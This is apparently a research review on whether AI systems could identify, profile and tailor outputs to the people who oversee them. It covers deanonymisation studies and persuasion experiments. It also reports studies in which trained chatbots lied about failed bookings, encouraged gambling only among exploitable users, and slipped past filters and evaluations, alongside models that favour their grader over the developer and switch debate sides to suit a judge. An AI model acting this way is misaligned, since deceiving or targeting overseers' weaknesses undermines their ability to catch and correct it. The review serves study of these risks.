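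The same researchers tested the agent on transcripts of an AI interviewing scientists about how they use AI. Such transcripts are close to what an assistant learns from an earlier conversation. The agent identified 9 of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, as far as the researchers could confirm by hand.

For larger searches, one model extracted clues from a person's posts, a search picked the profiles with the most similar clues, and a model then reasoned about which one matched best and rated its confidence. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of its matches were right, the method linked 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the correct LinkedIn profile, compared with 4.4% without the reasoning step.

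Lermen and colleagues warn that people who publicly link their accounts are easier to find than most. The percentages Lermen and colleagues report can't be compared directly with those of Desai and colleagues, who used different texts. But Lermen and colleagues' agent had much more to work with, because it had a summary of a person's whole posting history and access to the web, while Fable 5.2 had only one text and its training.

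A short list of candidates can make up for a weaker model. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) built an agent on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and asked it to suggest 20 possible authors for each of 1,000 news articles. Even with web search, its suggestions included the true author for only 1.2% of the articles. This rose to 78.1% when the agent could consult a database of journalists and samples of their work.

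The people who review an AI agent's work are usually a much smaller group than the world's journalists. An agent with six reviewers only has to tell those six apart, and a few old comments from each might be enough. It would not need to know their names or have seen their writing in training. None of these experiments used a review team, but the task looks easier than the ones the researchers did set. A reviewer whom a model cannot identify on the open web may therefore still be identifiable within a team.

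### What rewriting hides

An overseer could have an AI model rewrite her comments before the system receives them. Desai and colleagues tested this defence by asking Gemini 4 Argon to disguise each author's style while keeping the content. They made two rewritten versions of each text and had Opus 5.5 and Argon guess the author again.

The disguise worked best on the volunteers' unpublished reviews, where the two models' accuracy fell from about 41% to about 15%. On published reviews, accuracy fell from 21–24% to about 15%. On Reddit, Opus 5.5 dropped from 16.8% to 10.4% and Argon from 10.0% to 6.9%. The disguise made little difference for papers and stories. Opus 5.5 still named an author of 31.4% of papers, down from 34.7%, and Argon named the author of 15.8% of stories, down from 18.6%. The disguise protected well-known writers least. Opus 5.5 rated the writers of 34 stories as very familiar,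 and it identified the writers of 32 of these from the original text and an average of 27.5 from the rewritten versions.

The protection is partial because rewriting changes the wording but not the substance. If a reviewer always asks for the same missing experiment, the rewritten review will still contain that request. Desai and colleagues didn't test Fable 5.2, the strongest model, on the rewritten texts, so it might identify more authors than these figures suggest. Zhang and Zhang propose a more targeted version, in which the agent first identifies the features that gave the author away and then rewrites the text to remove them.

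Reviews that the detector labelled as AI-written were almost untraceable, as the 3.5% figure shows. A reviewer could therefore hide her identity by leaving much of the writing to a model, but she may then be letting it make some of her judgments too.

An overseer also can't rely on a model refusing to name her. Through the API, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 declined fewer than 2% of the requests. Refusals also depended on the software around the model. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments when it ran inside Claude Code, compared with 14 through the API. Even when a model refuses to name a writer, it may still have recognised her.

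Rewriting an overseer's words disguises only her prose, and a system may still identify her from the account she is logged in to. In an early run, Desai and colleagues saw Claude Code quote the account holder's e-mail address while working out who had written a text, and the account holder was indeed the author. They moved almost all of their author tests to the API to rule out this kind of help.

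### From a name to a weak spot

Unlike Kelsey Piper, raters who are paid to compare answers have often published little under their own names. The results for unfamiliar writers suggest that even the best models would rarely identify these raters from a single text. Piper found the same when she tried passages by friends who publish little.

The overseers with the most public writing are researchers and engineers, and some of them make the more important judgements, such as whether a model is safe to release. So the risk from naming overseers varies, and it may be greatest where a mistake would do the most harm.

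A system that correctly identifies its overseer may still not know that person's biases. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a user's name and professional background and asked what it knew about the person. It recalled specific public achievements for 61% to 71% of the famous users, though it sometimes hedged about whether the user was the celebrity or someone with the same name. With only an e-mail address, it was less certain. Public records cover people's achievements but rarely the kinds of argument that mislead them. A system might guess that someone who has championed a method for ten years will go easy on work that uses it. But to learn of Ben's weakness for anecdotes, it would need to see some of the essays he has marked, because his CV wouldn't show it.

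There is some evidence that models know more about a familiar person than a name and a list of works. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and the forum each one used, and asked it to write comments in each person's style. Opus 5.5 then tried to identify the person each comment was meant to imitate. For 166 people, it had both said it was familiar with them and recognised their real comments. It named 74 of them (45%) from at least one imitation. It named none of the 149 people it neither knew nor recognised. Since the same model wrote and judged the imitations, we can't tell whether they would convince anyone else. The imitations also show knowledge of how people write, which may be a poor guide to what those people will approve.

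None of these studies tested whether a model that recognises a person can predict which bad outputs that person will accept, so this is the least supported part of the argument.

### Predicting a rater without naming her

A system may not need to know an overseer's name to tailor its outputs to her. It needs some idea of how she will judge them, and her past ratings show that more directly than her published work does.

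Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, showed early on that models can learn patterns specific to the people who wrote their training data. They tested BERT, a small early language model, on three datasets of questions or sentences written by paid workers. When they told the model which worker had written each example, its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on science questions and from 82.9% to 84.5% on a much larger set of sentence pairs. Accuracy on common-sense questions rose from 53.6% to 55.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

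Geva and colleagues then trained the model to recognise the five most productive workers from the text alone. On the common-sense questions it scored between 0.76 and 0.91, where 1 means no missed or false identifications. On the sentence pairs, some 400,000 examples written by 380 people, it scored below 0.5. These workers wrote examples rather than judging answers, so they most resemble a rater who writes her own requests. The results suggest that such a rater would be easiest to recognise in a small pool where she does much of the work.

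Predicting what a particular person will decide is a separate task. In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict each person's own label instead of the majority's. They used eight datasets in which people had disagreed, for instance about whether a post was hateful or which of two jokes was funnier. They tried two ways of describing a person to the model. The first gives each person a list of numbers, which training adjusts to help predict that person's labels. The second gives each possible label a list of numbers and describes a person by averaging the lists for all the labels they gave to other examples. This average summarizes the person's habits, such as how readily they call something hateful, and requires no name or biography.

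These descriptions improved accuracy by between 4% and 17% on four of the datasets with more than 50 people. In one typical comparison, a model correctly predicted a person's label for the emotion in a comment 63% of the time from the text alone, and about 70% of the time when it also had a description of the person. Adding just the person's ID number to the text made predictions worse, and an ID is of little use until the system has learned about the person it refers to.

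Past ratings give a rough picture of a rater, but the size of the gains is a reason to worry a little less. On one set of posts that people had checked for hate speech, the same method added only one or two percentage points. The judgments in these experiments were also largely matters of taste. To exploit a bias, a system would have to predict where a person will judge wrongly, and the experiments did not measure that. But Deng and colleagues used models that are tiny by current standards, and some of the people had labelled only a couple of dozen examples. An agent that works with one reviewer for months will see more of her judgments, along with her reasons for them.

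A system with no history of a reviewer can still use her traits to tailor its output. The agent that put the statistical argument first could have inferred its reviewer's profession from a single question, without learning who she was. A wrong name may also be nearly as useful as the right one. When Piper tested a message from a friend who has little public writing, the model did not name the friend but guessed two other people from the same online chat group. If the members of a group share a bias, a system that recognises the group can exploit that bias without identifying anyone.

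Models do detect traits of this kind. Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread trained a system to translate the internal activity of Claude models into plain text, and the translations included user traits such as gender. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, trained decoders to read a model's inferences about its user from the same kind of activity. The decoders were more accurate than asking the model directly. They also predicted how the model would behave when the researchers altered its internal activity, which suggests that these inferences affect what it writes.

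## Whether systems learn to treat overseers differently

A system that recognises its overseer, or can predict how she will judge, may still treat her like everyone else. But training that rewards it for pleasing each overseer separately gives it an incentive to treat them differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this by training chatbots on ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful answers.

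### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

Developers usually train chatbots on the judgements of paid raters, but they also have an interest in using their customers' ratings, which cost nothing to collect. Williams and colleagues wanted to know what a model would learn from such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet invent thousands of users, each with a problem and an opening message. Training then repeated the same cycle:

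1. The chatbot talked to a sample of the invented users.
2. Another language model played each user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers counted the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. They trained the chatbot to write more replies like those with a thumbs up and fewer like those with a thumbs down, and began again with the updated chatbot.

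At first, all the users gave ratings that the chatbot could exploit. In one setting, it tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and users couldn't see the error. Within a few rounds, it learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In another, users told a chatbot therapist about an urge to gamble, steal or drink, and it learned to encourage them because they rated it highly when it did. When a pharmacist with a gambling problem suggested selling medication from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets, it praised the plan.

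Lying about the booking tool exploited a weakness that all users shared, because none of them could see the tool. Only some people would reward a therapist for encouraging a gambling habit, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. *Gameable* users gave high ratings for harmful encouragement, and the rest gave high ratings for good advice. The chatbot's input didn't include these labels, but it did include notes on each user's character. The notes implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the therapist, and that the others made their own decisions.

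Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to identify them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving appropriate advice to almost all the others.

If the chatbot had to treat all users alike, it would have done best by giving good advice, which 98% of users rewarded. By telling users apart, it could also win extra approval from the other 2%. This gain from knowing the judge can be very small on average. If harmful encouragement earned 3 extra points from each gameable user, giving it only to those users would raise the average rating across all users by just 0.06 points, but the chatbot could still learn from that difference.

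### Telling users apart by their favourite colour

Williams and colleagues worried that describing users as gullible made the task too easy, so they ran further versions in which half the users were gameable. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to target the gameable users faster than when the notes described them as gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made a safety-trained model more careful with those users.

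The colour version is the clearest case of tailoring in the study. Someone who likes red needs the same advice about gambling as someone who likes blue, so their needs can't explain why the chatbot treated them differently. It had learned from the ratings that people who liked red would reward encouragement.

In another version, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they continued the conversation. After training, 75% of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, as were 20% of its conversations with the others. It often misjudged which kind of user it had but acted on its guess anyway. When half the users are gameable, an uncertain chatbot has a fair chance of being rewarded for harmful encouragement, but if only 2% were gameable, that encouragement would usually lose it approval. Williams and colleagues expect the 75%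 and 20% figures to change with the share of gameable users, but they didn't measure by how much.

### Tests that missed it and safeguards that backfired

The researchers then ran their trained chatbots through two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. In one sycophancy test, a model answers quiz questions after the user has suggested a wrong answer. Even the chatbots trained only with gameable users often scored about the same as before training. The therapy chatbot trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference.

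Such a chatbot resembles a model with a *backdoor*, which is harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. General tests are unlikely to contain the trigger. Averaging results over many users is not much better for detecting the problem, because the 98% who get good advice outweigh the 2% who don't.

Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the behaviour. They mixed standard safety examples into each round of training, and in some runs these made up three quarters of the data. The therapy chatbot remained harmful but did better on the tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the safeguard had worked.

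Next, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before the chatbot could learn from them. This often reduced harm, but none of the four versions worked best in every setting. In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but some borderline ones got through, and the chatbot could still learn from them to encourage users. The booking chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of their trips, for instance by mentioning bad weather at the destination. GPT-4o-mini missed much of this, although it could see that the booking had failed and the researchers had told it that hiding errors from users was deceptive.

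The chatbot's own reasoning was not a reliable warning either. The researchers let a therapy chatbot, trained with users of whom 10% were gameable, write private notes before it replied. In these notes, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so a monitor that took them at face value would have concluded that the chatbot was trying to help.

The study's main weakness is that it used language models instructed to act as users instead of real people. The results therefore show how training on exploitable ratings affects a model, but not how many people give such ratings. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority is enough, which the 2% result supports. They also found that harmful behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to one small model.

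### Why paid raters are harder to target

Williams and colleagues note a limit to their result. A model in training generally has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn to exploit biases that raters share but not those particular to one rater.

They make an exception for raters who talk to the model themselves before rating it. Such raters reveal something about themselves in the conversation, as the simulated users with identical openings did. The chatbot treated the two kinds of simulated users very differently even though none had names or histories. The results on identifying people from their writing, which were weakest for people with little public text, may therefore understate the risk for these raters.

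The protection also disappears if a developer trains a separate version of a model for each user. Williams and colleagues expect this to make targeting worse, since all the feedback on each version comes from one person.

### Models that reason about their graders

In much of today's training, a program rather than a human rater scores the model's answers, for example by testing its code. Because the same program scores every answer, the model gains nothing from telling judges apart, but it may still act on what it believes about the judge.

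*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) measures how far models pursue what the grader rewards rather than what the developer wants. This is difficult when the two match, because a model that only pursues reward then behaves exactly like one that does what the developer intends. The researchers therefore made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the second copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing the task. Both copies then faced a coding problem in which they had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the task.

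Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved early and late in a training run without safety training:

| What the model believed the grader rewarded | Early version broke its promise | Late version broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

In both cases, the late version went along with the grader and against the supposed wishes of OpenAI's leadership. On 14 coding evaluations, the model also became more likely during training to adopt the grader's supposed preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. When users and leadership disagreed about such preferences, its choices changed comparatively little.

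A model can take account of its grader without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity during training. Anthropic found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of the sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, use *metagaming* to mean a model's reasoning about how people or programs evaluate and oversee it. This reasoning can be harmless, like a student wondering what will be on the exam and then studying the right chapter. A sceptical reply, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, quotes their statement that metagaming "does not in itself cause harm" and their observation that successful cheating remained very rare in the training they studied. Schoen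 and Nitishinskaya consider metagaming worth studying because a model would need it to get around its overseers.

In a more serious case from July 2026, OpenAI agents worked together to learn how a cybersecurity evaluation scored them (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). However, the scorer was an automated system rather than a person.

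### Sycophancy in chatbots with memory

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* provides evidence closer to everyday use, from chatbots that remember their users. In the study, 38 American students used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal dilemmas, with and without information about each student, and checked whether the models took the user's side too readily.

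A short memory profile of the student raised this kind of sycophancy by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference to GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. Llama became more sycophantic when it was given the student's full conversations, but also when it was given invented conversations unrelated to the student, so at least part of that change can't have been a response to the individual.

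The same researchers found a clearer link between a model's answers and the individual user when they asked two of the models to explain political topics. The students judged how well each model had understood their politics and how closely its explanations reflected their views. The explanations moved towards a student's views only when the model had inferred those views correctly, and then by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. A model that reflects someone's politics in this way has used what it learned about that person, though it has not necessarily exploited an error.

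How a system stores what it learns about a user seems to affect how readily it agrees with them. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compares models that read a user's earlier chats with models that use a memory system, which extracts notes from those chats. Across three memory systems and five models, the memory systems led to more sycophancy, meaning that models departed from a correct answer to agree with the user. Much of the increase came from extracting the notes, possibly because a note can preserve a user's mistaken opinion and leave out the discussion that corrected it.

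However, people who use a chatbot for several days may change for reasons unrelated to what it remembers about them. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study from Google DeepMind, 992 people asked a model for advice every day for five days. Some had a model that remembered earlier conversations, some had one that used their questionnaire answers, and some had one with no personal information about them. Several changes in how people interacted with the models came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation. A reviewer who becomes more lenient towards an AI agent after months of working with it may have got used to it, so her leniency alone doesn't show that the agent has learned her weaknesses.

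### Choosing a side to suit the judge

A model with a description of its judge and a reason to win may adapt to that judge without any special training. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025). They asked four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, for their opinions on 300 questions without an agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. They kept the 145 questions that each model answered consistently across repetitions and rewordings.

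Each model then had to persuade a judge and could choose which side to argue. The researchers described the judge as someone likely to disagree with the model. If a model had put professional duty above revenge, for example, it might face a vindictive judge who approved of vigilantes. The models often switched to the side the judge was likely to favour. When the researchers asked the same question without describing the judge, the models rarely switched.

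The effect appeared both in debate and in consultancy, where the model has no opponent. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

Switching may not have been a good strategy. The models were more persuasive when they argued for their original opinions, even though GPT-5 rated their arguments for the opposite side as clearer and more relevant. But the judge was a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the researchers told it to be objective instead of playing the character they had described. The experiment therefore couldn't measure what a model would gain by siding with a judge who really held those views. Haiku also picked the same side of a question whoever argued for it in 78% to 86% of its verdicts, depending on the format. If it shared the debaters' original opinions, this could explain part of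 the advantage they had when arguing for them.

The switching is also less alarming than it sounds. The researchers had told the models to win, and a lawyer who was free to choose sides might switch too. Since the questions had no agreed answers, a judge's sympathy for one side was not clearly an error that a model could exploit.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims were true, using claims for which the answer was known. Each judge gave a first answer, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and answered again. The researchers assigned the side each model argued, so the model couldn't choose the one a judge preferred.

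Debate raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points among both people with mainstream views and sceptics, from 63.2% to 70.1% overall. With a consultant, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with a consultant. Among sceptics, it was only 4.7 points higher, which could be due to chance. Strong beliefs therefore didn't prevent debate from helping, at least when the debaters couldn't choose their sides to suit the judge.

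The consultancy sessions also give some idea of what a model might gain by choosing its side. Rahman and colleagues report how accurate the judges were when the consultant agreed or disagreed with their first answer. From these figures one can calculate how often a judge ended up on the consultant's side:

| Judge's first answer | Consultant argued for that answer | Consultant argued against it |
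|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% of 135 sessions | 51% of 140 sessions |
| Wrong | 81% of 90 sessions | 75% of 83 sessions |
| All | 86% of 225 sessions | 60% of 223 sessions |

A consultant that knew the judge's first answer and could choose its side would usually do best to agree, but most of the advantage of agreeing came from cases where the judge was already right. When the judge was wrong, a consultant that endorsed the mistake won 81% of the time and one that corrected it won 75% of the time, a difference small enough to be chance. So in this experiment, a consultant that knew the judge was mistaken would have had only a weak reason to leave her mistaken. It could have a stronger reason if it also knew which arguments she found hard to resist.

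When a model in a debate takes the judge's side, its opponent argues the other side and can point out the judge's mistake. The model can still adapt its arguments to the judge, and neither experiment measured how much that would help.

### Looking for a case outside the laboratory

Training can teach a model to single out exploitable users, and models given a description of a judge often use it to choose which side to argue. None of these studies documents a deployed system exploiting the errors of a particular, named overseer. Showing this would require a reviewer whose mistakes are on record, and samples of the system's work from when it had information that she would review it and when it did not.

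Developers are in the best position to look for cases like this. Williams and colleagues found that another language model could recognise the harm in their therapy conversations. But this check works only on the kinds of input used to train the chatbot, because other inputs may not contain the cue it learned. Outside testers don't usually have those inputs, so they would have had little reason to ask the therapy chatbot for advice on behalf of someone who likes red.

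## How much tailoring adds to persuasion

A system that treats overseers differently may still gain little from doing so. The closest measurements of this gain come from research on persuasion, where *personalisation* means adapting a message to data about its recipient. Researchers give a persuader information about some people and withhold it for others, then compare how much each group's views change. The difference corresponds to the gain from knowing the judge, and both include the benefit of explaining things in terms the person understands. Estimates of the difference range from almost nothing to a large effect.

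### A very large study with a very small effect

The largest test is by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models tried to persuade people of a set position on a political issue, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation. In the last experiment, the four models moved people by 8.6 to 11.8 points.

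The researchers tried three ways of using personal data:

- They put the person's starting opinion, and the reasons the person had written for it, into the model's instructions.
- They trained models on earlier conversations together with the participants' opinions, reasons and nine further facts, such as age, gender and party.
- They trained a second model to predict, from all of this, which of a dozen or more possible replies would persuade that person most.

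On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and none of the three methods added more than 1 point. The typical conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so personalisation accounted for about a twentieth of the effect.

Some other changes increased persuasion more than personalisation did. Models told to argue with facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Training open models for persuasion, without personal data, added 2.3 points, but the same training added only 0.6 points to commercial models, not much more than personalisation did. Two techniques from political psychology, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive.

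The most persuasive models made the most factual claims. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion, so a personal profile added about as much persuasion as one or two more claims. Many of those claims were false. When a 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to argue using facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. If people give weight to many unchecked claims, that bias is shared rather than individual.

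### Two studies that found more

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 Americans each spent ten minutes debating either GPT-4 or another participant on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

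When GPT-4 had personal information about the people it debated, the odds that they would agree more with it afterward were 81% higher than in debates between two people without such information. Without the information, GPT-4 had no reliable advantage over human opponents. Human opponents who had it did no better than those who didn't.

The 81% figure compares personalised GPT-4 with people. Measuring what the personal data added requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. Salvi and colleagues first reported that this difference was statistically significant (P = 0.04), but their *Author Correction* (2026) changed the P value to 0.07 because of a calculation error. Their best estimate is that the data raised the odds by 48.7%, with a 95% interval from a fall of 2.9% to a rise of 127.6%. The study is compatible with both a large gain from personalisation and no gain.

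In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) tested short advertisements and political appeals on 1,788 people. In a typical test, ChatGPT's predecessor GPT-3 wrote one iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". Extraverts tended to prefer the first. Of 33 such effects across the studies, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

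Most of these tests compared a matching message with a mismatched one. An extravert who prefers the extravert's advertisement may just dislike the other, so these tests don't show that a matching message beats a good one written for everybody. The final study compared generic advertisements with ones ChatGPT wrote for 297 people, based on each person's most pronounced personality trait. For a weekend in Rome, people who saw the personalised version first rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale and said they would pay $117 more. That rise would be about 7 points on a scale from 0 to 100, far more than Hackenburg and colleagues found, although rating an advertisement is not the same as changing one's mind. For a pair of trainers, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

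### The cost of a wrong profile

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments, with about 650 people each, that measured donations. Participants read an appeal from each of six cancer charities, then could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities. People wrote some of the appeals and GPT-4.5 wrote the others. Some appeals were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a person of the opposite type.

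In the first experiment, personalised appeals didn't raise more in donations than generic ones. In the second, people donated 13.7% of their bonus after a personalised appeal, 11.1% after a generic one and 11.0% after a wrongly personalised one.

Ratings of GPT-4.5's appeals followed a different pattern. In the second experiment, readers rated the persuasiveness of its generic appeals 4.94 out of 7, its personalised appeals 4.93 and its wrongly personalised appeals 4.55. A system optimising for ratings would have done best to ignore the profile, since a correct one added nothing and a wrong one lost about 0.4 points. A system optimising for donations could have used even an unreliable profile, because a wrong guess barely reduced them. The example with three overseers involved the same trade-off.

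### A chatbot that read heart rates

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, gave a chatbot information that, unlike age or personality, changed from one reply to the next. Their 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size while GPT-4 Turbo argued against opinions they held. The chatbot received the measurements in two of each person's four conversations, and participants learned about this only halfway through the session.

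While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all conversations with a clear starting opinion, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 with sensing (53%) and 12 of 46 without (26%). On a seven-point scale, the average shift was 0.57 points larger with sensing, with an interval from 0.06 to 1.07.

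This would be a large effect, but its cause is unclear. In the conversations with sensing, the chatbot also had instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. In a preliminary test, judges rarely saw it adapt to emotion when it had only those instructions, and almost always did when it had the measurements too. So the measurements changed its replies, but they may not have helped it read the person correctly. It also asked fewer questions and made more plain statements, which might persuade people better whoever they are. Giving the chatbot somebody else's heart rate would help separate these explanations.

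### Steering decisions, and a model that warns

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, studied a setting closer to oversight, in which 120 people made decisions with an AI assistant's help. Participants chose which of two candidates to hire, how much file access to give a coding agent, which strategy to present to a board, and which fund to invest in. The assistant was honest for two of each person's decisions. For the other two, it had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired or gaining access to the user's whole home directory.

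The dishonest assistants got their way in 65.4% of decisions when people had no protection. Some of those people might have chosen badly anyway. For one of the two dishonest conversations, the assistant had the person's scores on five personality traits and answers about their experience with chatbots, programming and investing. The difference this made varied widely:

| Decision | Change in the dishonest assistant's success with a profile |
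|---|---|
| Hiring | −18.8 points |
| File access | −0.2 points |
| Investment | +3.7 points |
| Board strategy | +20.1 points |

None of these differences was statistically significant. There were only about 60 dishonest conversations for each decision, half of them with a profile, so a gap of 20 points represents about six people. The four differences average 1.2 points, but with so few participants the true average could easily be ten points higher or lower. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that profiles help, but it can't show that their effect is as small as Hackenburg and colleagues found.

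Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 9,408 simulated conversations, with language models in place of the human users, and profiles made no significant difference there either. Despite the large number of conversations, this is limited evidence, because the researchers found that no single model predicted people's decisions well, and a simulated user may lack the weaknesses that a profile would help to find.

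Half of the participants had a *warden*, a second model that read the conversation and privately warned the user of possible manipulation. The warden couldn't block the assistant or see its private reasoning. Dishonest assistants succeeded 30.4% of the time with a warden and 65.4% without one. The difference was 38 to 45 percentage points for three of the decisions, but only 19 points for hiring, where it could be due to chance.

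The warden also made people more suspicious of honest assistants, whose success rate fell by 8.6 points. In the hiring decision, the warden too often misclassified ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the user. Some of the drop in success did little harm, because users who refused an honest agent access to a folder usually offered to upload the files it needed.

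A warden doesn't have to detect whether the assistant is tailoring its arguments to the user, because it checks for manipulation of any kind. It may not have to be as capable as the assistant either. In the simulations, dishonest assistants succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as strong as themselves. However, these assistants weren't trained to get past a warden, and an assistant rewarded for doing so might learn which arguments don't trigger a warning.

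### Why the results differ

These experiments measured different outcomes, so their figures can't be compared directly:

| Study | What the AI knew | Outcome | Difference from personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinions, reasons, up to nine personal facts | Political opinion, 0 to 100 | +0.43 points |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six personal facts | Agreement after a debate | +48.7% in the odds, could be chance |
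| Matz and colleagues, final study | One personality trait | Rating of an advertisement, 1 to 7 | +0.43 (Rome), +0.17 (trainers, could be chance) |
| Caffier and colleagues | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | Share of a bonus donated | None in one experiment, +2.6 points in the other |
| Wei and colleagues | Heart rate and pupil size | Opinion, seven-point scale | +0.57 points |
| Wachowiak and colleagues | Personality and experience | Decision the AI wanted | −18.8 to +20.1 points, none significant |

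*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that findings conflict partly because researchers use personal data in such different ways. The quality of the message without personal data may also explain some of the conflict. Matz and colleagues' generic advertisement came from a one-line request to an old model, and Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so both left plenty of room for improvement. Hackenburg and colleagues' models could fill a nine-minute conversation with evidence, so knowing someone's age could add less.

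A conversation also gives the persuader information that a single advertisement doesn't. In one example from *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of persuasive dialogue, a client mentioned working as a "lab tech", and the model changed its argument to suit someone with a scientific outlook. So a model can still tailor what it writes without a profile. Hackenburg and colleagues measured only what the profile added to the conversation. They also found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, though some of that advantage must come from having more time to argue.

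The length of the exchange can't explain everything, since Wei and colleagues found a large effect in conversations of six to eight minutes. Their chatbot had information that people hadn't put into words, which might be more useful than a profile. The effect may also be smaller than it looks. With 24 participants, only a large difference will be statistically significant, so small studies that report an effect tend to overestimate it.

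Other researchers have done little to settle the question. For *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel found seven experiments, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared language models with human persuaders. On average, the models and the people were about equally persuasive. In these experiments, only Salvi and colleagues gave a model personal data. The search, which ended in May 2025, left out experiments without human persuaders, such as those of Matz and colleagues, but it shows how little evidence there was on the dispute at the time.

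Hackenburg and colleagues' estimate deserves the most weight on how much tailoring a political conversation to background facts about a person adds to persuasion. It is the only estimate precise enough to rule out a large average effect, and it held for three ways of using the data.

### From changed opinions to missed mistakes

No model in these experiments had a record of one person's errors, like the marked essays that would reveal Ben's weakness for anecdotes. *MERIT* (2026) describes an insurance sales system that keeps a similar record for each type of customer. It stores what happened in earlier negotiations and which concessions worked, and adds the eight most relevant lessons to its instructions before it replies. An agent could keep similar notes on which explanations get its code past a particular reviewer, and the persuasion experiments probably understate what it would gain from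 them. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models people's written reasons for their opinions, which reveal more about a person than demographics do, and this also added less than a point.

Most of the experiments measured opinions or preferences, and someone who changes their mind about a tax hasn't necessarily made a mistake. An overseer who can run the code or look up the source has a defence that a voter lacks, so tailoring may help a system less with her. If she can't check the work, she has to rely more on the system's account of it, and tailoring may help more. The file-access decision is the closest to real oversight, because the user had to approve or refuse an agent's request. Giving the agent a profile of the user made almost no difference there, but only about 30 people faced a dishonest agent that had one.

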